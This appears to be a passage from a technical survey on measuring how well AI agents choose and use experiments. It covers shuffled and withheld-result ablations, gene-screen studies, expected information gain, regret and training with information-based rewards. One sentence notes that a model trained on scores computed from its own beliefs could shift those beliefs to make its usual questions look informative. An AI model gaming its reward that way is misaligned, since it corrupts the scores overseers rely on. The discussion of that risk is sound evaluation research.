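Halving gains 71 percentage points over random cuts, about 2 from placement and 69 from adapting. Adapting therefore accounts for 97% of the gain in right answers, but 80% of the gain in bits. The shares differ because placement barely affects the percentage of right answers. Cuts at 1, 2, 3 and 4 would also give the right answer 5/16 of the time, although they provide only 1.31 bits.

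The adaptivity gap is the difference between the best adaptive design and the best batch design with the same budget. Here it is 69 points, or 1.69 bits. Four adaptive cuts always find the answer, while an agent that doesn't adapt would need all 15 cuts to be sure of it. The gap depends on the world and the budget, not on the agent. An agent that ignores its results gains nothing from the chance to adapt, even when the gap is large, and an agent that plans poor batches can gain more than the gap by adapting.

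### Worlds where adapting gains nothing

Take again the output that rises in a straight line with the dose, and suppose that each measurement has Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ. After measurements at doses x₁ to xₙ, the variance of the estimated slope is

σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average dose. The measured outputs don't appear in this formula, so the agent can calculate before it starts how precise any set of doses will make its estimate. No result can give it a reason to depart from the best design, with half the measurements at each end. The same is true of linear models with more variables, as long as the noise is Gaussian and known and any prior beliefs about the coefficients are Gaussian too.

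Small changes to the task can make adapting useful again. If the line might bend, early results can show where to look more closely. If the aim is to find the dose with the highest output, the first few results show which end to concentrate on.

The world with one hot position among 16 has no adaptivity gap in its score either, because a miss doesn't indicate which of the remaining positions is hot. Seeing each result only lets an agent with four tests stop when it finds the hot position, so it uses 3.6 tests on average.

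In worlds like these, an agent that uses its results perfectly will score the same in the batch arm as in the self-chosen arm. Before concluding that an agent ignored its results, an evaluator should therefore check that a perfect agent's scores would differ between the two arms.

### A guarantee for choosing one step at a time

Measuring the gap exactly requires the best adaptive plan, which is usually too hard to compute because it must specify a next experiment for every possible sequence of results. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) gives conditions under which a much simpler greedy rule comes close. This rule always runs the experiment with the largest expected benefit at the next step.

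Let Δ(e | ψ) be the expected increase in some measure of value from running experiment e next, given the results ψ so far. The guarantee has two main conditions:

- Δ(e | ψ) is never negative, so no experiment is expected to reduce the value.
- Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more, so waiting never makes an experiment more valuable.

The second condition is adaptive submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. When both conditions hold, the greedy rule achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the expected value of the best adaptive plan with the same number of experiments. With twice as many experiments, it achieves at least 86% of what the best plan achieves with the original number. The guarantee also assumes that the agent has the right prior probabilities and that its experiments don't change the underlying system. If the agent misjudges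 the benefits of experiments, the guarantee weakens gradually. An agent that always chooses an experiment with at least half the largest available benefit still achieves at least 39%.

The conditions hold for some measures of value but not others. In the threshold world, they hold for the share of positions ruled out. A cut at 12 rules out 37.5% of the 16 positions on average when made first, but only 25% once the agent knows that the threshold is above 8. The conditions fail for information in bits, because the same cut gives 0.81 bits at the start and 1 bit after that result. They also fail for the chance of a right answer, which rises by 6, 12.5, 25 and then 50 points over four cuts that each halve the remaining positions.

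The guarantee can therefore be weak when measured by an agent's score. The best plan rules out 15/16 of the positions, and a plan that achieved only 63% of that would still leave between six and seven positions on average. Halving is both greedy and optimal here, so it does much better than the guaranteed minimum.

Golovin and Krause also describe problems where the greedy rule gives no guidance. Suppose each experiment reveals one digit of a code, and only the complete code shows where a treasure is. If only finding the treasure counts, no single digit has immediate value, so a greedy agent has no reason to collect the digits.

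### Three ways to take the results away

In the batch ablation, the evaluator tells the agent its budget and asks for the complete list of experiments. The simulator runs them all, and the agent receives all the results together before answering. The agent needs to know from the start that it can't revise the list. Otherwise it may use its first choices on experiments that only make sense as the start of a sequence.

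In the withheld ablation, the agent chooses one experiment per turn as usual, but the software confirms only that the experiment has run. The agent receives all the results just before it answers. This is the same as the batch ablation for a perfect reasoner, but it keeps a language model's number of turns closer to that of an ordinary session, so a lower score is less likely to come from having less time to think.

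In the shuffled ablation, the agent sees a result after each choice, but the result belongs to a different experiment. When the agent works in rounds of many experiments, the evaluator can shuffle the results within each round. When it runs one experiment at a time, the false results have to come from elsewhere, such as another session. To test only the choice of experiments, the evaluator then gives the true results of the chosen experiments to a new session and asks it for the answer. Some tasks don't need this last step because the score counts how many of the chosen experiments succeeded.

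Shuffled results can do more harm than withheld ones, because an agent with false results may concentrate its experiments in the wrong place, while an agent with no results knows that it has none and can spread its experiments out. If a coin flip replaces the answer to each cut in the threshold world, a halving agent closes in on a random position. Its four cuts leave blocks of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 positions, and their true results provide 1.88 bits. Evenly spaced cuts would have provided 2.31 bits, and randomly placed cuts average 1.89.

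The harm is much greater if the agent also answers from the false results, because it then confidently names a random position and is right 6% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent that receives the true results at the end. The people who proposed blicket tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's tests may have had the same problem.

The gap between real and shuffled results therefore includes both the benefit of true information and the harm of false information. Withholding results avoids that harm but shortens the prompt and may require different instructions. Running both the shuffled and withheld arms shows how much each of these effects matters.

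### The dispute over gene screens

Two teams have used shuffled results to test language models that search for genes, and they reached opposite conclusions. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) used five datasets that record what happened to cells when researchers suppressed each of more than 18,000 genes. Each dataset has between 654 and 943 hits, which are genes whose suppression strongly affected a particular trait. The agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds and saw the results after each round. In the shuffled arm, the agent saw another gene's result for each gene it chose.

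*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) used microscope images of cells, each with one of about 8,000 genes disabled. In each search, the agent looked for genes that affect one feature of the images, such as the brightness of the nucleus, and chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The team ran ten searches for each of ten features in every arm of the study.

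The table gives the average number of hits per search. For Gupta and colleagues, these are averages over the five datasets.

| Study | Model | Real results | Withheld | Shuffled | Random genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Qwen2 7B | 27.8 | – | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | – | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | – | 54.1 | 30.3 |
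| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.8 | 20.1 | – | 11.0 |
| Wainrib and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.3 | 20.4 | 18.4 | 11.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models are insensitive to experimental feedback. In their abstract, they apply this finding to both molecules and genes, but they report shuffled results only for the gene datasets. Wainrib and colleagues report 53.4% more discoveries with feedback.

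The choice of measure explains little of this disagreement. The 53.4% figure comes from comparing the condition with withheld results to a more elaborate agent, which also saw each gene's side effects, kept a list of hypotheses, and averaged 31.4 hits. The simpler agent in the table found 44% more hits with real results than with withheld ones, and 59% more than with shuffled ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 2% fewer hits with real results than with shuffled ones. Gupta and colleagues ran each condition only five times per dataset, so they could have missed a small benefit, but probably not one of 59%.

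The choice of model probably matters more. Qwen found no more hits than random selection even with real results, so shuffling them could barely lower its hit count. Wainrib and colleagues' own results also varied by model. Feedback added 8.9 hits for Sonnet 4.6 but only 1.7 for Sonnet 4.5, a gain that was not statistically significant.

Sonnet 4.5 may have used its results better than that figure suggests, because it often proposed genes that were not in the library, and the software replaced these with random genes. This happened to 45% of its proposed genes with feedback and 33% without. If the replacements were hits at the random rate, about 3.1% of its valid proposals were hits with feedback and 2.5% without. This is a rough estimate, and the figure with feedback may be higher partly because the model made fewer valid proposals and these included its best guesses.

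The tasks also differ. Wainrib and colleagues gave their agent twice as many rounds, and it tested an eighth of the library instead of less than 4%. The lead over the withheld arm widened as the rounds went on, so a five-round search would have shown a smaller benefit.

The prompt also helped the model by including a list, made by a program after each round, of the most common opening letters among the names of the hits, along with instructions to look for similar names. Related genes often have similar names, so the program did part of the inference. The experiment shows that the whole system benefits from results, but not how much the model would benefit without this help.

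However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have benefited from using its results in Gupta and colleagues' task. Linear UCB, a standard statistical method that started with a numerical description of each gene and learned from the results, averaged 84 hits. Neither team ran its models on the other's datasets, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

Sonnet 4.6's performance in the shuffled arm fits the account of how false results do harm. The agent averaged 2 fewer hits than in the withheld arm, a difference that was not significant overall. But on two of the hardest features, it found about 30% to 40% fewer hits with shuffled results than with none. Wainrib and colleagues report that false hits led it to use its budget on unproductive gene families.

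They shuffled results only within each round, so the agent still saw the true number of hits in each round. If one round focused on a productive family, its high number of hits could still lead the agent to continue with that family.

Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026), in *Biology-in-the-loop*, revisited the dispute by withholding results instead of shuffling them. They tested models on 20 gene screens, with ten rounds of 100 genes. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many hits as expected from random selection when it saw the results, and 4.38 times as many when it didn't. For GLM-5.1, the figures were 4.00 and 3.65. Every model they tested this way did worse without results but kept most of its advantage over random selection.

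The benefit may be smaller here than with the cell images because the models' prior knowledge was more useful. With the cell images, Sonnet 4.6 found fewer than twice as many hits as random selection when it had no results, so it had more to gain from feedback.

Edwards and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,349 earlier screens to choose which genes to test next as results accumulate. In one screen, after the model had tested 300 genes and found 24 hits, its next 100 genes included 11 hits when it could see which earlier genes were hits and 7 when it could not. Both choices followed the same 300 tests, so the comparison isolates how seeing the results affected a single decision.

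Evaluators need many repeated runs to detect small differences reliably. In *ACED-Bench*, GPT-6.1 Sol fixed 50% of the simulated systems in its first run and 35% in a second run with the same systems and instructions (p = 0.039). If the second run had withheld the agent's results, an evaluator could easily have attributed the drop to that.

### Changing the record of past experiments

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), which describes an automated laboratory, cites Gupta and colleagues as showing that shuffled labels don't change what agents select. But Gupta and colleagues counted hits, and an agent can change its selections without finding more or fewer hits. Testing whether shuffled labels change the selections requires comparing individual decisions.

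To test whether an agent uses its results, *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's past actions fixed and changes the scores attached to them. In their main test, GPT-6 Astra saw 24 records of earlier choices and scores, then chose one of four ways to select training data for a classifier. To allow for random variation in the model's answers, the team made each request twice and subtracted the disagreement between identical requests from the disagreement between conditions.

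| Change to the record | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Scores attached to different actions | 81% |
| Scores hidden | 53% |
| Actions and their scores moved together to new places in the list | 0% |

Astra always chose the action with the highest average score, whether the scores were true or reassigned. It was therefore using the scores, and the order of the records made no difference.

In a follow-up test, Astra could run new experiments. Astra began with eight earlier trials of different ways to build a classifier, tested three more and submitted one. The results of its own three tests were always true. For comparison, a random search tested three options and submitted the one with the best recorded score.

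| Earlier scores | Astra | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.618 | 0.610 |
| Reassigned | 0.359 | 0.443 |

With true scores, Astra barely beat random search, so it gained little from choosing its own tests even though it depended heavily on past results. With reassigned scores, both methods did worse, probably because a poor option with a false high score could still look best after three accurate tests. Astra's performance fell more than random search's, so it must have chosen less useful tests, made worse use of their results, or both.

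In a separate test, Astra repaired faulty programs by choosing from 12 possible fixes. Reassigning the results of earlier fixes changed its first choice in 60% of cases but its final choice in only 17%. The average score on hidden tests fell from 1.00 to 0.875. Running the fixes seems to have exposed most of the false records.

### Readings during a year of experiments

Results can also arrive in stages. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) gives agents a simulated greenhouse with four compartments for one year, and each crop takes 180 days. An agent can set the temperature, light, carbon dioxide and ventilation. At the end, it recommends one set of conditions, which the simulator scores by profit in years with different weather.

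Ding and Feng tested whether readings taken while the crops grow improve the recommendation. Each language model planned its first planting without knowing which arm it would be in. The campaign then split into two copies, one where the agent could read sensors at any time and one where it saw only the totals for each finished crop. Because both copies began with the same crops, a lucky first planting couldn't favor either arm.

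Three low-cost models each ran two such campaigns at 48 sites. Their average profits were 0.30 to 0.76 euros per square meter lower with the extra readings, but none of the differences was significant. The confidence intervals ruled out a benefit of 2 euros, which Ding and Feng had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter.

The models' schedules help explain why. In at least 94% of campaigns with sensor readings, the model planted nothing new until the first crops had finished. By then it had their totals, so the earlier readings could no longer change what it planted next. Models could also have stopped a failing crop early, but did so in only one campaign.

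The models may still have used some results, because in both arms they received the totals from the first crops before the second planting. Ding and Feng withheld only the early readings, so their comparison doesn't measure how much the totals helped. An additional arm that also withheld the totals until the end would measure that.

The early readings may not have been very useful anyway. Ding and Feng also ran a statistical optimization program that left two compartments empty until mid-season so it could use the readings to decide what to plant there, and it didn't benefit from them either. However, it started from a standard grower's settings and ended with profits 4 to 5.6 euros higher than the language models'.

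To check whether the models had misread their evidence, Ding and Feng used other methods to generate new recommendations from 64 campaign records. None of these methods improved significantly on the original recommendations, so the models' weakness seems to lie mainly in where they started and what they chose to plant.

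## Scoring each chosen experiment against an ideal observer

The comparisons so far judge experiments by what the agent, or another reader, concludes from the results. In a hidden-truth world, the evaluator can also score each experiment when the agent chooses it, based on how much it is expected to reduce an ideal observer's uncertainty. The ideal observer is a calculation that starts with a stated probability for every possible truth and updates those probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. The score doesn't depend on the agent's final answer, so an agent can score well even if it misreads all the results at the end.

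### From uncertainty to regret

Let θ stand for the hidden truth, such as the position of the threshold. The observer's uncertainty about θ is the entropy

H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

which is 4 bits when 16 positions are equally likely. If experiment d gives result y, Bayes' rule turns the starting probabilities (the prior) into new ones (the posterior):

p(θ | y, d) = p(θ) × p(y | θ, d) / p(y | d)

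Igoe and colleagues' programs calculated expected information gain (EIG) for experiments with two possible results. For any number of results, it is

EIG(d) = H[p(θ)] − Σ p(y | d) × H[p(θ | y, d)], summed over the possible results y

A cut at 8 always leaves eight positions, which reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 3, so its expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit. The outermost cut, which tests whether the threshold lies above 1, leaves one position with probability 1/16 and 15 positions otherwise. The average remaining entropy is 15/16 × log₂ 15, or 3.66 bits, so the EIG of this cut is only 0.34 bits. EIG regret is the EIG of the best available experiment minus the EIG of the chosen one, so choosing the outermost cut gives a regret of 0.66 bits.

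After each result, the posterior becomes the prior for the next choice, so regret shows which choices were poor. The agent that halves three times and then repeats a question has regrets of 0, 0, 0 and 1 bit. An agent that opens with the outermost cut and then halves has all its regret on the first choice, and finds the threshold 56% of the time instead of 100%.

Average regret doesn't count experiments that the agent never ran. An agent that runs one optimal experiment and then guesses has zero regret, even though eight positions are still possible. Deb and colleagues' efficiency score similarly gives a perfect score to agents that rarely intervene. Evaluators should also report the total information gained.

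### Expected and realised gain

In one session out of 16, the threshold is at position 1 and the outermost cut gains all 4 bits. In the other 15 it gains 0.09 bits. The middle cut gains exactly 1 bit every time. A score based on realised gain would sometimes be four times as high for the outermost cut as for the middle one, although the agent could not have known it would be lucky. EIG averages over every result the agent might have seen, so luck does not affect the score.

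Averaging the realised gain over many sessions also removes luck, but only if the worlds come from the observer's prior. Suppose every world in a benchmark had its threshold at 1, while the observer still treated all 16 positions as equally likely. The outermost cut would then gain 4 bits in every session. Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) show in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* that, in general, the average realised gain equals the EIG under the true frequencies of the worlds, plus a term that grows with the mismatch between those frequencies and the observer's predictions. In this example, the EIG under the true frequencies is zero because the threshold never varies, so all 4 bits come from the mismatch.

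Kriz and colleagues also compared expected and realised gain as training rewards. They trained a small language model to play Twenty Questions, in which a player identifies a hidden target by asking yes-or-no questions, and rewarded one version for expected gain and another for realised gain. When the targets were animals, the version trained on expected gain identified 43% of them and gained 0.48 bits per question, compared with 34% and 0.42 bits for the version trained on realised gain. When the targets were celebrities, the version trained on realised gain identified more of them, 23% compared with 17%. The team trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

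### Estimating the gain by simulation

The threshold world is small enough to calculate EIG exactly. In larger worlds, evaluators often use a nested Monte Carlo estimator, which needs only a way to sample worlds and a formula for how likely each result is:

EIG(d) ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log [ p(yₙ | θₙ₀, d) / ( (1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ | θₙₘ, d) ) ]

The evaluator draws a world θₙ₀ from the prior and simulates a result yₙ in it. The numerator of the fraction is the probability of yₙ in that world, and the denominator is its average probability in M other worlds drawn from the same prior. A result that is much more likely in the world that produced it than in the others is strong evidence about which world it came from. The evaluator repeats this N times and averages the logarithms of the fractions.

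The estimate is too high on average. If the M worlds happen to include too few that would produce the result, the bottom of the fraction is too small and the logarithm is too large. If they include too many, the logarithm is too small, but by a lesser amount. Suppose results in the threshold world are wrong 10% of the time, so that the true expected information gain from the middle cut is 0.53 bits. With M = 1, the estimate averages 1.27 bits, which is above the 1-bit maximum for a yes-or-no result. With M = 10 it averages 0.58, and with M = 100 about 0.54. Raising N makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove this bias.

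Regret is the difference between two estimates, and subtracting them cancels only part of the error. With M = 10, the estimate for the noisy middle cut is 0.05 bits too high and the estimate for the noisy outermost cut is 0.02 bits too high, so the regret is 0.03 bits too high.

When results contain no errors, the simulated result may be impossible in all M worlds, which makes the formula divide by zero. Including the world that produced the result in the average prevents this. The estimate then tends to be too low, and it can't exceed the logarithm of the number of worlds in the average, which is 4 bits for 16 worlds.

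If an experiment has only a few possible results, the evaluator can avoid the nesting by using an equivalent formula:

EIG(d) = H[p(y | d)] − average over θ of H[p(y | θ, d)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who already knew the truth. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* because yes-or-no answers let them sum over the results directly. The squared error then shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

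### Regret in BoxingGym

Gandhi and colleagues used the nested estimator to score experiments in BoxingGym. Its ten environments include disease spread, dugong growth, predators and their prey, and people's choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The team tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of OpenThinker, with five runs of up to ten experiments per environment. They defined regret as the highest EIG among 100 random experiments minus the EIG of the agent's choice.

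GPT-4o had the lowest regret and also predicted new outcomes well in several environments, but Qwen2.5 32B predicted well in some environments despite higher regret. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that good prediction does not guarantee good experimental design. Six models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related, but Qwen2.5 32B's results show that a prediction score can't replace a score of the experiments.

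Some results also suggest failures of inference. GPT-4o's error in predicting the choices between rewards rose from 0.32 before any experiments to 0.87 after ten, where 0 is the error of a forecast based only on averages. An ideal observer's predictions would not get worse, on average, with more data. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to its few observations. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these errors are weak evidence about current agents.

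The best of 100 random experiments beats, on average, about 99% of the experiments that random drawing can produce. Zero regret against this baseline therefore means that the agent's choice was about as good as the top 1% of random experiments, which may be far worse than the best possible experiment. If only one experiment in 1,000 is outstanding, 100 draws will miss it about 90% of the time. An agent could then have zero regret without finding the outstanding experiment, and its regret would be negative if it did find it.

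This hardly matters in the threshold world. Even on the control panel with 99 settings, most of them useless, 100 draws include the middle cut 64% of the time, and the cuts next to it are expected to yield 0.99 bits. In a less familiar world, an evaluator can draw 1,000 experiments instead of 100 and check whether the best value rises. The evaluator also needs a fresh estimate of the best experiment's value, because the largest of 100 noisy estimates is usually inflated by chance.

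Regret does not compare the agent with random choice, even though the reference comes from random experiments. Without the average regret for random experiments, a reader can't tell whether a given regret is good or bad. In the threshold world, a random first cut yields 0.76 bits on average, so its average regret is 0.24. An agent with a regret of 0.24 on its first cut therefore chooses no better than chance, and the outermost cut is far worse than chance.

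### What the observer may get wrong

An agent may have good reasons for beliefs that differ from the observer's prior. Suppose it knows that in worlds of this kind the threshold is at position 1 half the time. It then expects 1 bit from the outermost cut and only 0.84 from the middle cut, yet choosing the outermost cut scores 0.66 bits of regret against the uniform observer. The evaluator can largely prevent this by drawing the worlds from a stated prior and telling the agent that prior, and meaningless variable names also help.

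A badly chosen prior can do lasting harm to a model trained on the score. Kriz and colleagues trained one model with an observer whose prior covered 100 varied animals and another with an observer whose prior covered 100 mammals. Under the second prior, asking whether the animal is a mammal is worth about zero bits. The model trained with the mammal-only prior identified 17% of the animals in a broader test, compared with 41% for the other model. Its training games had also featured only mammals, which may explain part of the gap.

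EIG also measures only the expected gain from the next experiment. Kriz and colleagues illustrated this limit with a task that has 32 diseases and 24 disease tests, of which only eight work in any one of three contexts. A further test reveals the context, which is unrelated to the disease, so its EIG is zero bits. A model trained on immediate gain avoided this test, while one trained on the gain over two steps learned to run it first.

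| Tests run | Trained on one step | Trained on two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 22% | 27% |
| 5 | 30% | 75% |

The table shows how often an exact Bayesian calculation could identify the disease from each model's tests, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of tests. One-step regret would have penalised the better model for its first choice. The remedy is to add the value of the best next experiment:

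two-step value of d = EIG(d) + average over results y of the largest EIG available after y

This takes much more computation and often changes little. In ordinary Twenty Questions, training on two or three steps raised the average gain by at most 0.02 bits per question.

A third difficulty is that the observer may value information the agent doesn't need. Suppose the agent only has to say whether the threshold lies above 12. A cut at 12 answers the question, but its expected information gain about the threshold's position is 0.81 bits, compared with 1 bit for a cut at 8. The agent therefore incurs 0.19 bits of regret for choosing the only experiment it needs. The evaluator should instead calculate the expected information gain about the answer, which is 0.81 bits for the cut at 12 and only 0.31 for the cut at 8. BoxingGym sets different goals in the same environment, such as predicting the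 number of infected people or estimating the infection rate, so a score based on all the parameters may suit one goal better than another.

The calculation is impossible when nobody can list the possible truths. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) has this problem in Twenty Questions, where the target could be anything the model can name. It asks the language model for a varied set of candidates, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and treats the rest as equally likely. This gives a usable estimate, but the estimate leaves out the value of a question that reveals a possibility missing from the set. In Unsatz, where the structures carry at least 48 bits, almost every sampled structure would be wrong, so such an estimate would be a weak basis for judging an agent.

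### Scoring under the agent's own beliefs

An evaluator can also ask the agent for its probabilities before each choice, in a copy of the session, and calculate EIG from those. Comparing this score with the EIG under the true posterior helps explain a bad experiment. Suppose an agent learns that the threshold is above 8, misremembers this as "not above 8", and cuts at 4. The cut's EIG is 1 bit under the agent's beliefs but zero under the true posterior, so the agent chose well given what it believed, and its error was in remembering the result. If an agent remembers the result correctly and still cuts at 4, both scores are zero and the error is in the choice itself.

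The score under stated beliefs isn't enough on its own, because it rewards overconfidence. If an agent is certain the threshold is at 11, every experiment has an expected information gain of zero bits under its beliefs, so its regret is zero whichever one it chooses. The stated probabilities may also have little to do with how the agent chooses, as with Igoe and colleagues' Ibis0.

Choudhury and colleagues show that results depend heavily on which beliefs are used to calculate EIG. GPT-4o identified 93% of hidden animals when its questions were chosen by EIG under the filtered candidates. When the team skipped the filtering and used the model's raw beliefs, which often contradicted earlier answers, it identified only 25%, compared with 45% when it was just asked for a good question. The raw beliefs may also have harmed its guesses, so poor questions may not explain the whole drop.

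Training a model on scores computed from its own beliefs also means that each update changes the scoring rule as well as the questions, as Kriz and colleagues point out. The model could raise its score by shifting its beliefs so that its usual questions look informative. Using an external observer keeps the scoring rule fixed during training.

### Using the score to guide and train models

BED-LLM uses expected information gain (EIG) to choose questions during the game. The language model proposes several questions, the program estimates the EIG of each, and the model asks the one with the highest estimate. Across six models and three sets of 100 targets, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting.

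Two variants show what the calculation contributes. In one, GPT-4o saw the same kind of candidate questions but used its own judgement to pick the most informative, and it identified 70% of the animals, against 93% with the calculation. In the other, the program chose the question with the most uncertain answer, ignoring whether knowing the target would settle the answer. GPT-4o's success rate on celebrities fell from 86% to 64%. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking whether a person prefers thrash metal to death metal. The answer is very uncertain, but it would be almost as uncertain if the player knew who the person was, so it reveals almost nothing about who they are.

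The calculation is slow because it runs at every turn. Amortised design moves it to training, using EIG as a reward so that the model learns to ask good questions directly. Hartmann and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 this way, and both ran at least 25 times faster than BED-LLM. The 7B model more than doubled its success rate on new categories, but the 14B model gained only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

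Those gains can't be credited to better questions alone, because Hartmann and colleagues rewarded the models both for asking informative questions and for recognising when to guess, which they treat as separate skills. They began training with only the second reward because the models rarely guessed. The 7B model later made many more explicit guesses, which could explain much of its improvement. Its accuracy rose only from 46.7% to 47.6% on MediQ, a test in which a model questions a simulated patient and then answers a medical question.

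Kriz and colleagues rewarded only information gain and trained the model's reasoning along with its questions. GPT-5 estimated how likely each answer was for each of 200 animals, so the observer was exact only relative to those estimates. The trained model outperformed the same model using BED-LLM in most of the four categories, and a game took 39 seconds instead of 40 minutes. On celebrities, it had the highest success rate of the models in the main comparison but not the highest information gain, which again suggests that the two scores can rank models differently.

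Their MediQ test keeps inference fixed, as the comparisons in earlier sections require. A model trained on simple medical guessing games asked five questions per case, and a separate copy of GPT-5 made every diagnosis from the record. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on skin conditions absent from training, and from 84.8% to 90.2% in other specialties. Because GPT-5 made the diagnoses from both sets of records, any real gain must have come from better questions. But the gains are four more correct cases out of 95 and five out of 92, and neither could reach significance on an exact sign test.

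### Good method without good answers

Some studies score choices by a rule of good practice instead of by EIG. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models on 174 hidden equations that combine three to five variables by basic arithmetic. The agent sets the variables, sees the output and proposes an equation. An experiment counts as strategic if it changes exactly one variable from the previous setting. The first figure in each table cell is the share of experiments that were strategic, from a sample of 24 equations, and the second is the share of all 174 equations that the model found.

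| Model | No help | Three worked examples | Step-by-step guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31% / 9% | 59% / 13% | 92% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 8% / 6% | 58% / 20% | 91% / 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% / 13% | 70% / 22% | 92% / 25% |

Knežević and colleagues conclude that models that explore more strategically do not necessarily succeed more often. With worked examples, the two Qwen models were equally strategic, but the larger one found 50% more equations. Guidance made the larger model far more strategic, but it found no more equations than it had with examples. Guidance also told the models when a hypothesis was wrong, so the gains in the last column may not come from better experiments.

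One arm of the study gives models ready-made data in which one variable changes at a time. Knežević and colleagues report consistent improvements for most models, but their figures are mixed. With no examples, Qwen2.5 32B rose from 5% to 10%, while GPT-4o fell from 22% to 17%. No model found more than 26% of the equations in this arm, so inference was a large obstacle for these older models.

The rule can also conflict with EIG. Suppose the equation is either A × B + C or A + B × C, and every variable starts at 1. Changing only A to 2 is a strategic experiment, but it has zero EIG because both equations give 3. Setting A, B and C to 2, 5 and 11 identifies the equation, since the first gives 21 and the second gives 57, although this experiment is non-strategic under the rule.

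The ideal observer has the opposite weakness, because it assumes perfect interpretation of the results. An experiment that changes every variable at once may let a program tell dozens of equations apart by testing them all, but a model that can only follow one change at a time may not be able to interpret the result. That model could reach a better answer from an experiment with some regret.

### When regret and selection gain disagree

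Regret assumes a perfect reader, while selection gain depends on the agent's own reading, so reporting both narrows down the explanation.

| EIG regret | Selection gain | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | The agent chooses well and can use the results |
| Low | Near zero | The agent misreads its results, or random data are almost as good |
| High | Clear | The agent beats chance but misses better choices, or the observer values the wrong thing |
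| High | Near zero | The agent chooses poorly, and its inference may be poor too |

An evaluator who has only one of the scores is most likely to be misled when an agent has low regret but almost no gain. The halving agent that reads its record correctly in one session out of ten has zero regret and gains 7 points. A perfect agent in the hot-position world also has zero regret and gains 2 points. The evaluator can tell them apart by giving a strong reader each agent's data and random data. The gap between the agent's data and random data is then 71 points for the halving agent and still 2 for the perfect agent.

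When regret is high but the agent clearly gains from its choices, the evaluator should first recalculate the regret for the question the agent had to answer, and then over two steps. If the regret falls sharply, it was high because of how the observer was set up, as it would be for an agent that ran the context test first. If it stays high, the agent could choose better. For example, the agent that halves the possibilities three times and then repeats a question gains 21 points but has a full bit of regret on its last experiment.

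High regret with no gain shows that the agent's choices need to improve, but it doesn't test the agent's inference, because the agent never had good data to interpret. Giving the agent expert-chosen evidence would show whether better choices are likely to help.
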